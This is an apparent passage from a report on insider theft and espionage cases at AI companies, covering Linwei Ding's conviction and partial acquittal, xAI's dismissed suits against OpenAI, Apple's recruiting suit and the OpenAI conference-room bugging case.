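After the verdict, Ding's lawyers argued that the government should have identified which parts of each document it considered secret. The Justice Department replied that they had misunderstood the law, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria refused an acquittal or a new trial on 29 June 2026 but postponed deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

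### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google's security team noticed 66 files, some of which contained information about Google employees, and at first suspected that he was about to take a new job and poach colleagues.

An investigator, Bradley Fuller, video-called Ding on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job, was not looking for one, and had kept the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public material from his job. Fuller closed the case while more than 1,000 files were still in the first account.

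On 14 December Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the stolen files from the first account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. Two days after resigning, he tried to open internal documents, including some he had no permission to see.

That night someone outside the company, whose identity is not publicly known, told Google about the investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network within an hour and searched his account history. This time investigators found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Many of the file names matched internal code names for Google's most advanced AI chips.

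The investigators also checked the cameras at the entrance to Ding's building and saw his intern scanning his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, the last of which was the day of the video call. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said that employees quite often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. Google had software to catch an employee whose badge and login were in different places, but The Wire China reported that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

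Ding came to the office the next morning on a guest badge and repeatedly failed to log in. He deleted thousands of PDF files and the voice-changing program from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google's logs recorded the deletions, and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal cloud account. Google collected the laptop and his phone on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, a day before his flight.

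### Why nobody noticed the first year of uploads

Google had a record of the uploads all along. Its monitoring system collects about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and its transfer-tracking software records six million events a day. That is too much for people to review, so the security team relies on programs to pick out suspicious cases. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding copied the documents in a way that removed the identifying details these programs searched for. Ding's job also entitled him to read the documents, so opening them would not have looked odd.

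This accounts for the period up to December 2023, but not for why the investigation on 8 December went no further. Google knew by then that Ding had moved company files to a private account, and it had the older logs. Fuller nevertheless accepted a signed statement from Ding, who was left free to download the files to his own computer. When Google searched the logs three weeks later, it found the earlier uploads almost immediately. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, called the work of Google's insider threat team "horrific".

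### Whether Ding meant to benefit China's government

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The espionage charges, unlike the theft charges, required proof that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government or a body it controlled.

The government's evidence for this came largely from the autumn of 2023. In early November Ding met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. He reported that it would co-invest 10 million yuan, and that it would provide computing power and project support if MiraclePlus's founder took part in Ding's company. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. On 17 November he circulated a presentation that cited two Chinese government policies supporting AI development.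 His conference pitch listed prospective customers including Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank under a government ministry. A company memo from 14 December outlined plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

Around the same time, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese state sponsors such programmes to attract people who have done research abroad by offering salaries, funding or laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he intended to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

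Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges well before the trial. Ding asked him to dismiss them, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused in 2025 because the statute does not require this, Courthouse News reported. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

After the verdict, Ding's main objection was about timing. The uploads in the charges ended on 17 April 2023, months before the meetings and the talent application. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent in spring 2023 from his dealings that November. Casey Boome, for the government, answered that it would be remarkable if no rational juror could find that Ding already intended what he later did. In June, Boome argued that the jury could date the plan to work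 with state bodies as far back as May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

The history of the two start-ups counts against Boome's argument. In May 2022 Ding was talking to a privacy computing company that had recently received money from Ant Group, a private payments firm. The plan for a supercomputer first appears in the trial documents in February 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Ding had uploaded more than half of the 105 documents long before then. He may have hoped from the start to use them in China, but that is different from intending to benefit its government.

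The government also argued that Ding had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he was certainly courting state customers. Chhabria did not see how moving already stolen files to another device could be a new theft, and he said that prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one. The indictment charged Ding with possessing the secrets as well as copying them, and he still had them in December, but the dates in all 14 counts ended in April. Grant Fondo, who represented Ding, said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

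On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, the evidence suggested that between September and December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called the case "the rare criminal trial" that ended in a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

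The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, took this as an example of how even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent. The facts fit the judge's description, since Ding went from one company to another, changed products and failed to persuade the first investors he met. That does not look like a plan to supply a government, but clumsiness is only modest evidence about motive, because an incompetent person can also want to help a state.

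The point about money is easier to dispute than the one about timing. Any benefit to a foreign government counts under the espionage statute, and a state-owned company that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it. A seller can want both to be paid and to satisfy the customer. The government's case would have been much stronger if Ding had made his first uploads in November 2023, after meeting Lingang.

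### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put his fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) put it at $25,000. Ding, who holds a green card, could also lose his right to live in the United States.

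Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts reinstated, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The act allows sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) listed the five as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the investment manager Qiji Chuangtan, two of its venture capital funds and a related management centre.

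The sanctions on the two funds and the management centre block all their property under US jurisdiction and prohibit all transactions with them except the import of goods, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the three entities' shares or debt. OFAC also issued a licence that allows companies to wind down existing business with some of the sanctioned entities.

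The State Department asserted that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft" on or after 5 January 2023. That period covers only the last few months of Ding's main series of uploads, and by either account of its founding, the company was established after those uploads or around the time they ended. The claim that it benefited is more plausible, because Ding used his knowledge of Google's platform to promote the company to investors. The department said MiraclePlus provided seed money in return for a stake. The incubator, founded in 2019 by former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, has far more to lose than Zhisuan because it invests in whole cohorts of start-ups.

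China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It attributed the country's progress in AI to its own research and investment, and denied that stolen trade secrets had contributed.

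## xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI: a departing engineer and the rival that hired him

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had just left for a job at OpenAI. It accused him of copying the files behind its chatbot, Grok. In September it sued OpenAI as well. The alleged beneficiary was a direct competitor less than an hour's drive away, whereas Linwei Ding's files would have helped start-ups in China. Judge Rita Lin quickly barred Li from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI's files were gone from his devices. But she dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice, because xAI alleged a lot about what its engineers did before they left and very little about what OpenAI did.

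### The share sale and the upload

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and his job gave him access to components across all of xAI's technology. xAI paid him partly in shares. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company arranged for him to sell about $4.7 million of them in June 2025 and, at his urging, another $2.2 million in July. He received the money on 23 and 25 July.

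xAI alleges that on 25 July Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate saying that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

The share sale is weaker evidence than the deleted logs, because anyone planning to leave a private company has an ordinary reason to sell their shares first, whether or not they intend to take anything else. The sale does suggest that Li was already planning to leave when xAI approved the second sale, which the company says it did partly to keep him. xAI also says that he accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned. But in its answer to the later suit, OpenAI (2025) says that it sent the offer on 28 July, the day Li resigned, and that he accepted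 by 1 August. If those dates are right, the alleged copying came before the formal offer, though the two sides had been talking for weeks.

xAI found the uploads on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that is supposed to detect and prevent such transfers. The software had recorded the copying but evidently had not stopped it, and Li had already left. Still, xAI took 17 days to notice, while Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

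xAI demanded its files back the same day. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. xAI says that at these meetings, with his lawyer present, he admitted taking the files intentionally and covering his tracks, and put this in a handwritten statement. The complaint paraphrases the statement without quoting it, so it is unclear whether he also admitted that the files were trade secrets or that they were meant for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) noted that the complaint neither named OpenAI as a defendant nor alleged that Li ended up working there.

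On 18 August Li signed an agreement that let xAI's investigators copy and search his devices and accounts. xAI then discovered that he had changed the password to the most important account on 11 August, after receiving its letter. He had not handed over the new password, and his lawyer said Li did not remember it. The investigators also found accounts Li had not disclosed, some of which held xAI material. The lawyer said Li did not remember those either. xAI sued on 28 August.

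### The restraining order and Li's silence

The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li and his home, car and hotel room. Agents took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and Li learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. These details come from Li's court filings, as described in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden.

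The investigation has shaped Li's defence. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that Lin would issue a restraining order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves.

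Lin signed the order later that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to list everywhere he had kept it, supply his passwords and help recover any he had forgotten. He could buy new devices as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones.

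The order also barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone. This gave xAI considerable power over his career. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never started there.

Li then invoked the Fifth Amendment against many of xAI's questions. His lawyers argued that naming the devices, the accounts or anyone who had received the data would give evidence to prosecutors. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to attend a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, but could refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. Beck Reed Riden pointed out that in a civil case xAI can ask the court to hold his refusals against him. The reported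 defence is therefore about his right to stay silent, and outsiders can learn little from it about why he copied the files or what he meant to do with them.

A hearing on a longer-lasting injunction was scheduled for 2 December 2025. Lin's later rulings in favour of OpenAI did not settle xAI's claims against Li, who was not a defendant in the OpenAI suit. In one ruling, she said that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees".

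### What xAI said it had lost

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, and had enticed Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Li allegedly uploaded the entire code base to a personal cloud account. Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature, to send code and other files from his work laptop to a personal device. One of those files was a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans and commercial contracts.

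The first complaint against Li vaguely described the stolen secrets as technologies with features better than ChatGPT's. An amended complaint against OpenAI in October was more specific. The table follows Beck Reed Riden's summary of the material xAI claimed as trade secrets, including secrets that some departing employees had merely known about.

| Material | How it could help a competitor |
|---|---|
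| Grok's source code and architecture, with its training and fine-tuning methods | Shows which techniques xAI settled on, so a rival can skip some experiments |
| Methods for splitting text into tokens | Can let a model handle the same text with less computation |
| Methods for making the model behave safely | Save some of the trial and error in that stage of training |
| Designs for the clusters that run Grok for users | Help a rival serve more users with the same chips |
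| Ways of cabling, powering and cooling data centres | Help a rival put new chips to work sooner |
| Product roadmaps, performance figures and research plans | Let a rival time its own releases and see what xAI is giving up on |
| Supplier relationships and prices | Strengthen a rival's hand in negotiations |

Grok's weights are not on the list. Training code is often more useful than weights to a large developer that trains its own models, so their absence does not make the claim trivial. But xAI's statement that the material could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars" is hard to believe in OpenAI's case. GPT-5 came out days after Li's last day at xAI and, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, matched Grok 4 with far less training compute, so OpenAI probably had little to learn from xAI about training.

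Information about data centres is a more plausible attraction. xAI said its former senior finance executive had taken a job at OpenAI that focused on data centres and overlapped with his old role. But according to OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the original complaint did not allege that he had downloaded or disclosed anything. OpenAI also said that he first contacted it several weeks after leaving xAI, and that he left because he objected to unlawful conduct there.

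### When a new employer is liable

A company suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that it owned a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. An employee who copies secret files by deceit may have misappropriated them even when acting alone. The new employer is liable only for its own conduct or for what the employee does in the new job.

An employer can be liable for acquiring a trade secret from an employee or job candidate only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the person had no right to pass it on. An interviewer who hears a clever idea may not know either of these things.

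Alternatively, the employer may have used the secret, either directly or through an employee doing their job. OpenAI compared two earlier cases. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, the plaintiff accused a former employee of conspiring with a competitor, downloading thousands of files and keeping them when he started work there. The judge dismissed the claim against the competitor because nothing suggested that the employee had used the files after changing jobs. In *Flexport v. Freightmate*, Lin herself let a claim go ahead in 2025 in which the new company had allegedly kept the secrets and quickly launched a product with functions similar to those of the stolen code.

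The third possibility is inducement, where the employer directs or encourages the theft. This was xAI's main theory, and Waymo had made a similar allegation against Uber in an earlier dispute over self-driving cars.

Some states also recognise "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a person in a similar new job cannot avoid using the old employer's secrets. California courts reject it because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). xAI therefore gained little from showing that its former staff had valuable knowledge and now did similar work for a rival.

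### xAI's evidence and the first dismissal

xAI's case for inducement rested heavily on timing. An OpenAI recruiter messaged Li on 24 July to say that she was sending a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. Li allegedly uploaded the code base the next day, although to his own account. The same recruiter was talking to Fraiture, and both men used the encrypted app Signal to communicate with her. xAI also claimed that Li had given OpenAI a presentation containing confidential information on 13 July. OpenAI was supposedly dissatisfied with it and kept him waiting until he had taken the code. Both engineers then received generous offers.

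OpenAI answered most of these allegations. It said that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li did not have permission to upload anything, and it published screenshots of the emails and the folder's contents. It also said that the presentation never took place. xAI said in its own complaint that Fraiture deleted the code while on garden leave, when a departing employee stays on the payroll but does not work. He started at OpenAI on 2 September. If he no longer had the files, he could not have used them there, although he might have remembered some of their contents.

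OpenAI also questioned how well xAI had protected its secrets. It said xAI had employees use messaging apps on their own phones for work, and sometimes kept sending company information to those phones after the employees had left. Lin did not need to decide this point, but it is relevant to two of the eight departing employees, who admitted to keeping work chats on personal devices and later sharing information from them with a third party xAI did not identify.

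Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. She found that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they make misconduct by the defendant plausible, not just possible. The dismissal was therefore not a finding that OpenAI was innocent or that Li's alleged theft had not happened.

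Lin considered the employees one by one. Li and Fraiture had allegedly taken files while talking to the same recruiter, but this did not show that the recruiter had encouraged them. Another employee had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, and two had only changed jobs. The eight departures taken together did not support xAI's case either. Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She was also concerned that a looser rule would put companies at risk whenever a new hire had taken files from an old job.

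xAI's earlier success against Li made this suit harder to win. As Tishler observed, the restraining order had kept him out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that he had used its code while working there. It would have been reckless to let him start just to improve a lawsuit, and the order probably did more to protect xAI than damages years later would have done.

### Routine questions and the second dismissal

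Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint and refused its request for six months to investigate. She said xAI should have looked into the facts properly before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

An AI developer in xAI's position has difficulty showing that a rival used its stolen code, because the best evidence is on the rival's computers, and a plaintiff usually gets access to those only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs in other industries have relied instead on evidence visible from outside. Beck Reed Riden gave the example of *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars. An expert testified that a new competitor could not have developed its driving abilities independently in the ten weeks since a key employee had left WeRide. The competitor had also mounted its radar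 in the same unusual place, where WeRide's code needed it to be. A suspicious jump is harder to pick out in AI because developers release new abilities so often, and OpenAI was an established company with its own technology. However, since September 2025 Lin had allowed xAI to seek evidence from third parties in the case against Li.

The new complaint, filed in March, focused on Li and his recruitment. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted information about Grok's development and advanced training techniques, Konduparty (2026) reported. xAI's new evidence included OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects and discussions of where he would fit best.

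On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again. She considered the practices xAI objected to "routine" parts of hiring, and warned that xAI's reading could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). An employer can hardly judge an engineer without asking about past work, and a candidate can usually answer without revealing secrets, so the question does not imply a request for confidential details. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any such details. Without that knowledge, even a real disclosure in an interview would not have made OpenAI liable.

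The reasoning is sound, but employers could abuse it. A skilled interviewer could ask pointed questions about a competitor's training methods and later claim to have been assessing the candidate. Such questions would look less routine if the interviewer asked for a document, pressed for a figure that only insiders knew or made the job depend on the answer. xAI did not persuade Lin that OpenAI had done any of this.

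She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again, and said that further amendment would be "futile". News reports give no sign that xAI has appealed. OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*.

### Apple's claims about hardware recruits

Less than a month later, on 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over its recruitment of Apple hardware engineers. OpenAI is developing AI devices that may compete with the iPhone and has hired more than 400 former Apple employees. The suit also names io Products, the hardware start-up that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two OpenAI employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu.

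Apple alleges misconduct by OpenAI itself of a kind that xAI could not allege. Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly asked candidates still at Apple to bring prototypes, batteries and circuit boards to interviews. One candidate was surprised that people had done so and said that he "didn't know we could take those from the office", according to Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*. A request for an unreleased component is much harder to pass off as a question about past work. Because Tan is a senior executive, his alleged requests are also easier to attribute to OpenAI than a junior recruiter's would be. Apple also says that OpenAI gave new hires a checklist, compiled by Tan, that helped them avoid detection by Apple's security staff.

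xAI also could not show that Li or Fraiture did anything with its code while working at OpenAI. Apple, by contrast, alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of its confidential hardware files after he joined OpenAI in January 2026, using a security bug and a laptop he had never returned. Apple also says he joked about his access in messages to a colleague still at Apple, who kept giving him information and later joined OpenAI herself. Apple still has to show that he used the files in his new job, or that OpenAI was otherwise responsible for what he did.

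Apple also alleges that someone at OpenAI, whom it does not name, tried to use a secret metal-finishing technique by asking one of Apple's suppliers to carry it out and misleading the supplier into thinking that Apple had agreed. If Apple can prove this, it will, unlike xAI, have an outside witness to OpenAI trying to use a secret.

Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, found Apple's claims about OpenAI as an institution much broader than its accusations against Tan and Liu, for which Apple has messages from its own devices. Apple says misconduct was normal across departments and levels of seniority, and expects OpenAI's internal records to prove it. xAI never got far enough to see such records.

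Apple says that it wrote to OpenAI in February about its concerns and got no reply. If OpenAI received that letter, it will be harder for the company to argue that it had no reason to suspect material that arrived afterwards. In the xAI case, by contrast, OpenAI complained that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI what was missing so that they could look for it, and that xAI sued without telling them. In its first response to Apple, in July, OpenAI said that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" and was still reviewing the lawsuit. Tan did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

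## The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI, which both xAI and Apple accused of taking their secrets, believes that one of its own engineers spied on it. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. A hidden microphone leaves no record on the employer's network, unlike the file copying that Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li allegedly did.

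### The room and the recorder

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had previously worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). He was an engineer on the product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He was not authorized to enter the executive room or join meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors said in the complaint that those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's relations with governments and other companies.

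*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the preparations described in an FBI agent's affidavit. About six weeks before the recorder was placed, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. Anyone arranging a meeting might ask the same questions, so they mean little without what came later.

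Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to design a recorder. The user asked for continuous recording, live listening, a way to download and delete recordings, and encryption of the memory card. The USB connection was to be "power-only", drawing electricity from the host without exchanging data. The user later mentioned a second unit that would start recording when it detected speech, and then a third. Investigators connected the account to Alfozan because it referred to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers and internet addresses with it. The identifiers are the stronger evidence, since married couples often share an internet address. The complaint does not charge his wife.

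The recorder, which someone had wrapped in toilet paper, was a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot.

### How investigators connected it to Alfozan

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed, so investigators estimated the time from other evidence. The recorder's firmware, the software stored on the board, dated from 28 September. The device was therefore installed between then and its discovery two days later, unless the date was wrong or someone updated the firmware after installation. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September, and on ten different days that month. The footage is suggestive but does not show him entering the room.

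OpenAI had put a camera in the room by 5 October. At 1:20 that afternoon, it filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. This footage is much stronger evidence, because someone who did not know about the recorder would have had little reason to look there.

The same day, security staff opened a bag left in a printer room. It held Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a second Seeed board, which they removed. He told the company he had lost the bag, and he collected it the next day. He then reported several items stolen from it, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a power bank, but he did not list the circuit board. Owning such a board is legal, but finding the same model in his bag makes it harder to argue that someone else built the first one.

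OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and that it had identified the employee who planted it (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The company did not explain what the models had done. They may have analysed the firmware or searched office records for someone who fitted the evidence. Either would have helped investigators find a suspect, but a jury can judge the footage, the hardware and the account records without relying on a model's conclusions.

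The company's statement and the prosecutors' account also differ in other ways.

| Subject | Complaint and affidavit | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The device | A small commercial circuit board hidden in toilet paper | A sophisticated device designed to evade detection |
| Encryption | The files "may have been" encrypted; OpenAI's forensic copy yielded none that anyone could read | The device had advanced encryption |
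| Other devices | A second board in Alfozan's bag, and prompts about further units | Evidence that he planned to plant more around the office |
| Material taken | No recording recovered from the memory card | No sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data |

Anyone can buy the board, so any sophistication in the recorder was probably in its software, which a chatbot apparently helped with. Officials also described the case in stronger terms than the charge supports. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications and spoke of a threat to national security, but the complaint contains no stated purpose for the recordings.

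### What a rival could learn by listening

Executives often discuss a decision before anyone writes it down, and the written version may omit their doubts and the options they rejected. A rival that heard the discussion would learn which research OpenAI's leaders were prioritizing and how confident they were in it.

Information about failed approaches could be the most valuable to another large developer. Hearing that a method looked good in small tests but stopped helping in a large one could save a competitor an expensive training run. The competitor could not ask a recording follow-up questions, as it could a new hire, but a product engineer hired from OpenAI would probably not know what the executives knew.

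A release date is useful for a shorter time. A competitor could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices the week before, but the information is worthless once the product is out. Security weaknesses also lose their value once somebody fixes them. Until then, an intruder who heard a conversation about an unpatched system or an understaffed security team could learn where to start, and then steal weights or code that nobody mentioned in the meeting.

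The room also hosted briefings with government officials. A foreign government might care more about these briefings than about any technical information, since they could reveal what the United States knows about a model's abilities or wants from its developer.

Recordings from a conference room would be a poor substitute for a training recipe, because executives are unlikely to read out the hundreds of settings a training run needs. Much of what they say would be routine. Sorting through it used to take a lot of work, but AI models can now transcribe and search hundreds of hours of speech cheaply.

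Recorded speech also takes up far less space than weights. At 16 kilobits per second, which is enough for intelligible speech, 100 hours fill about 720 megabytes. A recorder that saves to its own memory card does not need to connect to the company's network, so transfer logs and data loss prevention software cannot detect it. The company has to rely on locks, cameras and room searches instead. OpenAI let only executives and their assistants book this conference room, but the footage from 5 October suggests that others could walk in.

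Meetings also limit how far a company can compartmentalise its knowledge, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed, because leaders have to combine the parts to make decisions. If a rival acts on what it hears, perhaps by dropping a line of research, its products may contain nothing for an analyst to compare with OpenAI's.

### Why the charge is interception

The federal Wiretap Act protects spoken conversations that people reasonably expect nobody to intercept. Prosecutors have to prove that Alfozan intentionally used a device to intercept such conversations or tried to. They do not have to prove that the conversations were valuable or that he succeeded, which helped their case in October, when nobody could read the files on the memory card. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

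Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison but is harder to prove. Spoken information can be a trade secret, since the law covers intangible information, but prosecutors would have to identify particular facts in the conversations that meet the legal definition. Even if they charged only an attempt, they would need evidence of what Alfozan meant to do with the information, and the complaint contains none.

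In November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's own computer also held several hundred sound recordings. He had made dozens of them at OpenAI over the course of September, during meetings or other conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. Many of these included discussions of "what may be trade secrets". If the recorder went into the executive room around 28 September, the earlier recordings must come from another device, another place or an earlier visit. Some may be legal under federal law, which generally lets people record conversations they take part in, although California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential one.

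They also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). That would be closer to what Ding did. The allegation is compatible with OpenAI's October statement, which covered only weights, source code and customer data and reflected what the company knew at the time.

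The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. Both accounts could be accurate, because a recording may contain a trade secret without showing that its maker meant to exploit it.

### The Saudi connection

To charge economic espionage, prosecutors would have to show that whoever stole or tried to steal trade secrets intended or knew that this would benefit the Saudi government or someone acting for it. The evidence they have described so far is mostly about a job. Prosecutors said that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a planned AI venture in Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports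 that in May 2026 this person told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and that he allegedly replied "100" in agreement. Alfozan also said that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026).

These contacts came before the alleged bugging, so the timing is better for prosecutors than it was in the Ding case. But no one asks for information about OpenAI in the reported messages, and an engineer can discuss a job abroad without offering his employer's secrets. Prosecutors would also have to show that the royal or the venture was acting for the Saudi state. Alfozan is also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, and an investor could have private reasons for wanting to know OpenAI's plans.

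To charge him with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors would need evidence that he was working on behalf of the Saudi government, for example under its direction. They would not need to show that a trade secret was involved.

Much of the other evidence concerns whether he would flee. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. His lawyers said he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months, and that 96 of the 138 flight bookings in his email since 2021 were one-way. His frequent one-way bookings make the tickets less suspicious, but the purchase date helps him less because the alleged questions about meeting rooms began around mid-August.

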